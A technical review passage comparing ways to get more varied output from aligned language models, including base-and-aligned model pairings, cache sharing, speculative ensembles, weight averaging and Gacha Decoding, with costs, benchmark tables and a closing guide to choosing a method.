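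This formula holds only if the program can choose which model to use without running the other, as with random switching. BACo's probability rule requires the base model's top probability at the start of every word, regardless of which model generates the word. The punctuation rule, as the paper's main text describes it, also requires the aligned model's top token. BACo's best router uses both rules, which is consistent with its measured speed of about half that of the aligned model.

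Catching up saves time, but both models still process nearly every token, so total computation stays close to double that of a single model. On a busy server, the extra computation uses capacity that would otherwise go to other users.

### Where nudging's 15% comes from

Fei and colleagues built a version of nudging that updates both models' caches after every round. With a 7-billion-parameter aligned model guiding Llama-2-70B, it ran at 0.87 times the speed of the large model alone, so it took about 15% longer.

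A rough count gives a similar figure. If Nudging calls the aligned model ten times in 100 tokens and generates 16 tokens each time, the aligned model makes 160 passes. If each pass takes a tenth of the compute of a pass through the large base model, they add the equivalent of 16 large passes, or 16%. With two models of equal size, as in BACo, the same procedure would add 160%. Nudging adds little compute because its aligned model is small as well as rarely used.

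Fei and colleagues also compared nudging with two methods that combine the models' predictions at every token. They ran all three methods on 100 school mathematics problems with Gemma-2 models, using API calls without caching.

| Method | Seconds for 100 problems | Relative to nudging |
|---|---|---|
| Nudging | 286 | 1 |
| Average ensemble | 3,026 | 10.6 |
| Proxy tuning | 5,330 | 18.6 |

Without a cache, the model has to process the whole text again on every call. For a 100-token prompt and a 200-token answer, it processes about 40,000 tokens in total if called once per token, but about 3,900 if called once every ten tokens. Nudging calls the base model about a tenth as often as the other methods do, which accounts for most of the difference.

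Nudging wastes some work in this set-up. The base model writes 16 tokens per call, and the program discards everything after the first uncertain position. If nudging tokens make up a share $R$ of the answer and each call produces $L$ tokens, the discarded share of the base model's output is at most

$$\frac{L}{1/R + L - 1}$$

For Llama-2 on open-ended requests, $R$ was 15.7%, which gives a limit of 75%. The measured share was 73%. Even so, nudging finished much sooner, because the number of calls affected the running time more than the number of tokens per call.

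These ratios are a poor guide to models running on one's own hardware. With caches, an ensemble of a 27-billion and a 2-billion-parameter model needs one large and one small pass per token. Judging by size alone, that is about 7% more computation than the large model needs by itself. Proxy tuning, which uses two small models, would add about 15%. Nudging would then not be clearly faster.

### Storing the aligned model as an adapter

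Most of the extra memory goes on a second set of weights that differs only slightly from the first. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids the duplication. Instead of changing a weight matrix $W_0$ directly, training leaves it alone and learns a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, the correction needs only 131,072, less than 1% as many. The program can switch the correction on for the aligned model and off for the base model. Wang and colleagues suggest this for BACo, and it could cut the memory for weights to nearly that of one model. But developers usually publish aligned models as full sets of weights, so somebody would first have to train an aligned adapter. The number of passes would also stay the same.

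An ordinary adapter still needs its own cache, because it alters the keys and values of every token it processes. *Activated LoRA* (2025) applies the adapter's correction only from a chosen point in the text onwards. The keys and values before that point are identical to the base model's, so the adapter can reuse the base model's cache. The base model can't reuse the cache for tokens the adapter has generated, however, and has to process those itself. The design therefore suits a single handover, such as a base-model opening followed by an aligned continuation, better than switching at every word.

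Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) built this into vLLM, a widely used serving program, in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*. In the best cases, with prompts of 65,000 tokens and only 16 tokens of output, the adapter's step finished 58 times faster than with ordinary adapters, and its first token came more than 100 times sooner. The adapters contained random numbers, so the tests measured speed but not the quality of the text.

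### Can the aligned model read the base model's cache?

Other researchers have tried sharing caches between models that weren't specially trained for it. Rajput gave two ordinary adapters the base model's cache for all of the prompt except its last token. With 8,000 tokens of context, the first output token came after 30 milliseconds instead of 486. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 54.4% to 49.8% in one test but by only 0.8 points with a second training run, so the size of the loss is uncertain. The program copied the cache for each adapter, so the adapters didn't actually share memory.

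Fully fine-tuned models lose more quality when they reuse another model's cache. In *DroidSpeak*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested eight pairs of related models, some of them a base model and its fine-tuned version. Reusing the whole cache cut most pairs' scores on the HotpotQA questions by more than half. But only about 11% of layers caused large drops. Recomputing those layers and reusing the rest preserved nearly all the quality, and let the system read prompts up to 3.1 times faster and serve up to four times as many requests.

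Two methods from 2026 let models share a cache in other ways. *CacheBridge* translates one model's cache into another's with simple linear maps, which works across models of different sizes. Earlier translation methods took 2.8 to 11 times as long as rereading an 8,000-token text. Qu and colleagues cut the average wait for the first token by 30 to 98%, depending on how busy the system was. *PrefillShare* instead fine-tunes the receiving model to work from the base model's cache, because without this training, accuracy declined and eventually collapsed as the reused share of the cache grew.

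The large gains all come from long texts. A request for a story may be only 50 tokens long, so sharing would save almost nothing. On Rajput's 655-token prompts, sharing saved 8 milliseconds on answers that took almost three seconds, but the answers took longer overall because the model wrote more. These experiments measured accuracy and speed, not variety. An aligned model that works from the base model's cache might write more like the base model, or it might just write worse.

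### Speculative decoding is faster but no more varied

Speculative decoding also uses two models, so people may mistake it for a way to combine them. A small model drafts several tokens, and the target model checks them all in one pass. According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), this typically makes generation two to three times faster.

Let $q(v)$ be the drafting model's probability for a token and $p(v)$ the target model's. The program accepts a drafted token with probability $\min(1, p(v)/q(v))$. If it rejects the token, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement in proportion to $\max(0, p(v)-q(v))$. The chance of a rejection equals the sum of these differences over the whole vocabulary, so the total probability of writing $v$ is

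$$\min(q(v), p(v)) + \max(0, p(v)-q(v)) = p(v)$$

The drafting model has no influence on the result. In the earlier example of the girl's name, suppose the base model drafts and the aligned model is the target:

| | Lily | Rosa | Ingrid | "of" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model drafts | 30% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Drafted and accepted | 30% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Written after a rejection | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
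| Final probability | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% |

The last row is exactly the aligned model's distribution. The checks remove all the variety that the base model offered.

*Speculative Ensemble* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) checks the drafts against the *blended* distribution, so the output follows the blend exactly. With an arithmetic mixture, the program accepts drafted tokens at a rate at least equal to the drafting model's weight in the mixture. This minimum is 50% at equal weights and would be 70% in the example. The two models also take turns drafting. When one model checks and accepts the other's tokens, the same pass produces a further token, which the other model checks next.

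One pair tested was the base version of Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a chat model made from it. An equal blend of the two ran 1.41 to 1.58 times faster than with ordinary blending. If ordinary blending takes twice as long as running a single model, the faster blend takes about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Across the pairs tested, the gain was larger for programming than for summaries, because models agree more often when the format is strict. Stories would probably gain less than programs.

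Wang and colleagues think the same idea would suit BACo. With the probability rule, for example, the aligned model could draft a few words and the base model could read them all in one pass. The program would keep the words up to the first place where the base model's top probability fell below the threshold, and the base model would write the next word. This would give the same distribution of answers with fewer passes.

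### What each method needs from an interface

Many commercial interfaces return only text or, at most, the probabilities of a few top tokens. Fei and colleagues say the usual maximum is five. Their average ensemble worked within that limit by halving the probability of any token that appeared on only one model's list. Proxy tuning needs much longer lists, because five-token lists from its three models might have no token in common. They used the top 100 tokens for it. Five-token lists would also limit variety even more than the 16-token lists mentioned earlier.

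| Method | What the models have to provide | Shared vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Draft-and-refine | Text | Not needed |
| Selection | Text, or a score from a reward model | Not needed |
| Nudging | The base model's top probability, and continuations of a partial answer | Not needed |
| BACo, probability rule | The same, with continuations from both models | Not needed if switches fall between words |
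| Logit blending | Scores for as many tokens as possible from both models | Needed |
| Proxy tuning | The same from three models | Needed |

If one model treats "Ingrid" as a single token and the other splits it in two, a blending program has no matching pair of scores to add. The conversion to bytes described earlier solves this problem but requires extra computation.

Nudging and BACo both need a model to continue a partial answer, but a chat interface may start a new reply instead. BACo's punctuation and function-word rules can work without probabilities, but they still need the model to continue from partial text.

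Draft-and-refine has none of these requirements. The two models can come from different companies and run on different machines. For example, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to refine drafts from an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model.

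## When is a second model worth having?

Most two-model methods use considerably more computation per answer than a single model, so the fair comparison is with the best single-model method. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang et al., October 2026) raised that standard by getting highly varied answers from a single aligned model, using a random number generator to make some of the model's choices.

### Choosing ideas by lot

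For an open-ended chat request, Gacha Decoding works as follows:

1. The model names up to four decisions that would shape an answer. For a story, these might include the setting and the narrator.
2. For the first decision, the model lists at least 24 distinct options. A random number generator outside the model picks one, with equal chances for all.
3. The model does the same for each later decision, taking the earlier choices into account. Once a story is set in ancient Rome, the next list might include gladiators or a conspiracy in the senate.
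4. The model lists eight overall approaches that fit the choices so far, and the generator picks one.
5. In a fresh conversation, the model writes the answer from the request and the choices.

Four decisions with 24 options each and then eight approaches allow about 2.7 million combinations, although many of them would lead to similar answers.

The two-model methods rely on the base model's more spread-out next-token probabilities, but Gacha Decoding hardly needs that spread. A model that recommends Hawaii on every run can still list 24 destinations when asked. In the earlier girl's name example, the aligned model wrote "Lily" 90% of the time. If it instead lists Lily, Rosa and Ingrid and the generator picks one at random, each name comes up a third of the time and the nonsense word "of" never appears. That gives 3 effective choices, compared with 2.6 for the equal geometric blend, which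 also produced "of" 5.8% of the time.

Geng and colleagues also tried greedy decoding, which removes the model's own randomness. With GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the diversity score on chat requests fell only from 10.08 to 9.62. List prompting, which requests many answers in one response, relies on chance to make one list differ from the next, and its score fell from 7.62 to 4.71.

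The outside generator is essential. When Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose at random from its own lists, its score fell from 10.61 to 5.34, because it favoured options near the middle. Base models are also biased, and when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, they favour 37, as people do.

### How much variety it adds

The table shows results for Opus 4.8 with 256 answers per prompt. Diversity is a Vendi score, the effective number of different answers, computed only over answers that pass a quality check. An answer passes if a judge model scores it at least 95% as high as the average answer from ordinary sampling on the same prompt. For stories, the Vendi score is averaged over eight aspects, such as genre, setting and narrator.

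| Method | Chat: diversity | Chat: answers passing | Stories: diversity | Stories: answers passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 1.84 | 94.8% | 5.53 | 79.5% |
| Verbalized sampling (a list with a probability for each answer) | 4.10 | 95.4% | 6.91 | 46.8% |
| Persona prompting | 5.54 | 93.8% | 8.37 | 83.8% |
| List prompting | 7.87 | 88.7% | 5.65 | 19.0% |
| Gacha Decoding | 13.12 | 79.5% | 11.84 | 97.8% |

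On chat requests, Gacha Decoding was 7.1 times as diverse as direct sampling, but about one in five of its answers failed the quality check, compared with one in twenty for direct sampling. On stories, it improved both variety and quality, raising the judge's average score from 15.2 to 17.3 out of 20. When asked for a horror story about a Singapore apartment, it produced several in the second person, which no other method did in 256 attempts.

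The story results may make Gacha Decoding look somewhat better than it is. Every method's prompt named the eight aspects that the test would measure, and Gacha Decoding can use that hint especially well because it can turn each aspect into a decision and randomise it.

The gains also grew with the model's ability. Geng and colleagues ran five sizes of Qwen 3.5, from 2 to 35 billion parameters, and compared diversity with each model's score on an instruction-following test. Direct sampling tended to become less varied on chat requests as scores rose, while Gacha Decoding became more varied. If that continues, alignment training will help Gacha Decoding even though it makes direct sampling less varied.

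Gacha Decoding also weakens the conclusion by Karouzos and colleagues that inference-time methods alone can't address the loss of diversity, because it gets varied answers from the same weights while leaving the narrow probabilities unchanged.

### What the comparison leaves out

Geng and colleagues compared Gacha Decoding with the methods in the table. On some models, they also compared it with a higher temperature, random strings in the prompt, and a two-stage method in which the model writes its own plan. None of these baselines pairs a base model with an aligned one, so no experiment shows whether Gacha Decoding beats BACo or a base-model draft.

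Indirect evidence suggests that whether a second model is worth having depends on model size. Prompting for variety did badly in the BACo experiments, which used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, which used much stronger models, list prompting was often the best of the older methods. A small model that follows instructions poorly may write short, repetitive lists, in which case adding a base model would help more. One could test this by running list prompting and the two-model method on an open model family with several sizes and looking for the size at which their ranking changes.

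Geng and colleagues also don't compare how much compute the methods use. Gacha Decoding makes about seven model calls for each chat answer: one to plan, four to list options, one to list approaches and one to write. That is nearly 1,800 calls for 256 answers, while list prompting needs eight because each call returns 32 answers. Geng and colleagues report that about 55 Gacha answers are as diverse as 256 from list prompting, but even those take 385 calls. The number of calls is only a rough guide to compute, because calls differ greatly in length. For short answers, list prompting may well need less compute to reach a moderate level of variety. On Qwen3.5-27B, it was almost as diverse as Gacha Decoding on chat requests (11.01 against 11.29, with 128 answers per prompt). Stories are too long to list many at a time, and most of the listed ones failed the quality check.

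Giving every option an equal chance is also wrong for some purposes. If 60% of real users would ask a travel assistant about price and 1% about wheelchair access, a generator that picks evenly from a list will make the rare request far too common. A base model has learned from text in which common things appear more often than rare ones. Kang and colleagues relied on this when they simulated users by having a base model continue the conversation, with no instructions beyond a label marking the simulated person's turn. For simulating survey respondents and test users, where the frequencies matter as much as the range, the base model's probabilities still have an advantage.

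### Base models can narrow too

An assistant-style opening can make a base model's output less varied. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) prompted the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. One prompt began "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Another put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words.

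With the plain prompt, Llama compared time to anything from a rubber band to a worm. With the assistant's greeting, 87% of its metaphors called time a river. Olmo 3 called time a thief in 85% of its answers, and Qwen3 did so in 76%. Other topics narrowed less, and the most common image for language made up only 21% of Llama's answers.

Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about other subjects. A favourite image then emerged for four of the five topics, though the training data contained none of those images. Adding one example of a favourite raised its share to between 48% and 92%, while adding a single metaphor about food, such as time as a sandwich, had no effect. They conclude that alignment reveals and strengthens preferences the base model already has. The evidence covers one small task, and the fine-tuning used only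 one model.

In Switch Generation, the base model takes over after 50 tokens of an assistant's prose, which may narrow its answers much as "Sure! Happy to help." does. Draft-and-refine and selection avoid this because the base model never sees the assistant's text. They still depend on the examples in the prompt. Three well-known metaphors used as examples also narrowed the base model's answers, and less common ones moderately reduced this narrowing.

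### Averaging the weights into one model

Someone who wants part of the base model's behaviour without running two models can average their weights. With $\theta$ for the full set of weights, the simplest version is

$$\theta_\lambda = \lambda\, \theta_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\lambda)\, \theta_{\text{base}}$$

Averaging the weights of the two models produces one model of the original size, with the usual memory use and speed. It needs no training and no graphics card. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) builds series of such models from Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, mostly with a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. The paper measures accuracy and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), but not the effect on variety.

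The Switch Generation experiments by Feng and colleagues included two tests of variety. The "greedy soup" from the safety tests, a kind of weight averaging, at first appears to do extremely well on them. This method normally adds a checkpoint to the average only if that improves the soup's score on development data.

| Method | Models running | Poems | Film reviews (variety) | Random numbers (lower is better) | School mathematics |
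|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 24.55 | 13.76 | 0.26 | 27.2 |
| Aligned model | 1 | 77.70 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 56.8 |
| Greedy soup | 1 | 77.95 | 13.91 | 1.11 | 58.1 |
| Proxy tuning | 2 | 72.60 | 19.56 | 0.37 | 44.5 |
| Logit merging | 3 | 53.80 | 10.75 | 0.22 | 38.3 |
| Switch Generation, one switcher per task | 4 | 70.25 | 17.39 | 0.44 | 59.6 |

The soup matched the aligned model on poems and the base model on film reviews, and it beat Switch Generation on poems while using a quarter as many models. If a single set of weights achieved all three results, two-model methods would add little.

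But the scores suggest that the soup was a different model for each task. It came within three points of the best single checkpoint on 16 of the 17 tasks other than random numbers, and the best checkpoint was the base model for some tasks and the fine-tuned or aligned one for others. We would expect this if the procedure chose mainly one checkpoint for each task. That would also explain the very poor score on random numbers, if the selection treated a higher score as better there, as it is on the other tasks. The paper doesn't state whether the same soup was used for all the tasks.

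On this reading, the film-review figure shows only that the base model writes varied reviews, and the poem figure shows only that the aligned model scores well on poems. DARE-TIES, another way of merging the same checkpoints, did worse on both (47.90 and 10.60). Better evidence for a one-model compromise comes from the method in the blending section that resets only some of the aligned model's layers, because its developers tested the same models for variety and quality.

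A related method trains the base model further before adding the effect of alignment. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) takes the difference between the aligned and base weights, trains the base model on creative writing to get new weights $\hat\theta_{\text{base}}$, and then adds the difference back with a scaling factor $s$:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{base}} + s\,(\theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

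This is the weighted average above with $\lambda = s$, except that the result also contains what the base model learned from the stories during the extra training. The next step is reinforcement learning.

A second model can also be used just to help generate training data. Sahu and colleagues trained a single model on text that BACo had generated. More examples generally made its stories more varied, up to 12,000 for Llama 3.1 8B, and answers to general instructions worked better as training data than the same number of stories. For someone who expects to generate many thousands of answers, running two models once to create training data may cost less than running both for every answer.

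Developers who do their own pretraining can also use the method in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), which pairs pretraining documents with short descriptions of their content. The model learns how these descriptions vary across all its data, and later training changes how it writes an answer for a given description without changing that variety. In tests with 2.5-billion-parameter models, the models' stories stayed more varied than after ordinary fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning data was narrow. Like Gacha Decoding, the method separates choosing an idea from writing the text.

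### Which base models people can still get

Closed models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are available only as services, so outsiders could use their base versions only if the companies offered them, as OpenAI did for some researchers with GPT-4. Geng and colleagues found that users can't even change the temperature of these newer models when thinking is on.

Several open-weight developers do publish pretrained checkpoints:

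| Developer | Pretrained checkpoints | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Used in many of the two-model experiments |
| Allen Institute for AI | Olmo 3 7B | Also publishes the model after every later stage |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, in several sizes | |
| Google | Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 | |
| Mistral | Ministral 3 8B and 14B | |
| Arcee AI | Trinity Large (about 400B) and Trinity Mini (26B) | Also publishes earlier checkpoints |

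Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025. Open-weight releases don't always include a base model, so anyone planning to apply BACo or blending to a newer model family needs to check for one first.

The meaning of "base model" is also changing. *The Base Model is Dead* (Singh, 2026), a talk by Arcee AI's head of pretraining, describes a shift in pretraining data from broad web text towards material that prepares a model for reasoning and software work. Web text made up roughly 85% of GPT-3's training mixture but only 15% of that of MAI-Thinking-1, a recent reasoning model, though the two figures may not use the same categories. Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining data includes question-and-answer examples of the kind that developers used to reserve for supervised fine-tuning. According to VentureBeat, developers typically add instruction data in the later phases of pretraining.

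Arcee AI has released TrueBase, a checkpoint from before those phases, when the model had trained on 10 trillion tokens, none of them instruction data. The ordinary base model, described in Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, comes from the same run after 17 trillion tokens. Comparing how varied their outputs are would be a good way to find out what the later phases do, although the ordinary base model has also had more training. Both have about 400 billion parameters, which makes them too large for most individuals to run. A similar early checkpoint exists for the much smaller Trinity Mini.

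Instruction data may have made newer base models less varied, but this is still uncertain. Fortier and colleagues found that Qwen3's metaphors converged with less prompting than the other models' did. They suggest that it may have been trained on more instruction-like text, but they didn't examine its training data. Base models may also have learned part of the assistant's manner from ordinary writing about helpful people. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in aligned models' internal activations that corresponds to the assistant's character. Pushing the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B in that direction made them describe themselves as helpful kinds of people.

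Some recent base models still behave like older ones. When the University of New Mexico gave Ministral 3 8B Base the prompt "List three causes of World War I.", it continued with a page from a homework-help site, including user names and timestamps. The fiction developers mentioned earlier found the 14B version quite capable of following instructions, so a model can evidently do both. The base version of Olmo 3 also produced much more varied output than the models trained from it, although its own training included a late phase on a special data mix.

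### Reasoning models

Many current aligned models write a long chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they answer. A base model hasn't been trained to do this, so splitting the reasoning between the two models word by word could introduce errors.

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem in the BACo experiments by switching the reasoning off, but that can reduce accuracy. When Karouzos and colleagues switched it off in Olmo 3's Think model, accuracy fell by 18% on school mathematics and 32% on programming problems. The judge's ratings of its stories fell by only 4%, and the stories became slightly more varied, perhaps because the reasoning had led the model towards standard plots. Word-by-word sharing without reasoning is therefore much more acceptable for fiction than for technical work.

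Another approach keeps the reasoning but has the base model write only before or after it. A reasoning model can refine or select base-model drafts with no change to the method, since it reads them as ordinary text. It could also reason first and then write only the visible answer jointly with the base model, though the base model would have little left to vary if the reasoning had already specified, say, a girl called Lily. Nobody seems to have tested how varied such answers would be.

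A base model can learn to write reasoning, and it starts out more varied than an aligned model. *Mid-Think* (2026) provides some evidence from reinforcement learning on mathematics, where Qwen3-8B-Base began with the most spread-out next-token probabilities of the versions tested, but the spread soon collapsed during training. The aligned Qwen3-8B had little spread from the start. A partly trained checkpoint might therefore be a better partner for a reasoning model than a plain base model.

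More varied reasoning doesn't make up for weaker reasoning, however. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each school mathematics problem in GSM8K improves the accuracy of the base version of Olmo 3 by 24%, but that of the Think model by only 0.4%, because the Think model's answers are nearly all the same. The base model still stays well behind, since it starts from 56% and the Think model from 93%.

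### Choosing a method

Gacha Decoding kept reasoning switched on in all its experiments and needs only the model's text output, so it is the natural first choice for a strong or closed model. A second model is more worthwhile when the available aligned model is small, when examples are scarce, or when the output has to reflect how people really write.

| Situation | Sensible first choice | What a base model adds | Main uncertainty |
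|---|---|---|---|
| Few seed examples (about three) | Base model drafts, aligned model refines | About 4 or 5 points on school mathematics in the BARE tests | Nobody has compared it with Gacha Decoding or with refined lists |
| Many seed examples (100 or more) | Aligned model with different examples in each prompt | Little, for a dataset of 1,000 problems | Larger datasets may need more seeds |
| Long fiction | Gacha Decoding with a strong aligned model, or a base model if a writer will choose the passages | Occasional highly original passages | Gacha Decoding's tests used short stories |
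| Simulated users or survey respondents | Base model writes, aligned model selects | More realistic frequencies | Realism varied with the dataset and the base model |
| Closed model | List prompting for short answers, Gacha Decoding for longer ones | Drafts from an open base model, which the closed model can refine | Gacha Decoding takes about seven calls per answer |
| Safety-sensitive use | Aligned model alone, with a content filter | Extra variety, but weaker safeguards | Gacha Decoding has no published safety test |
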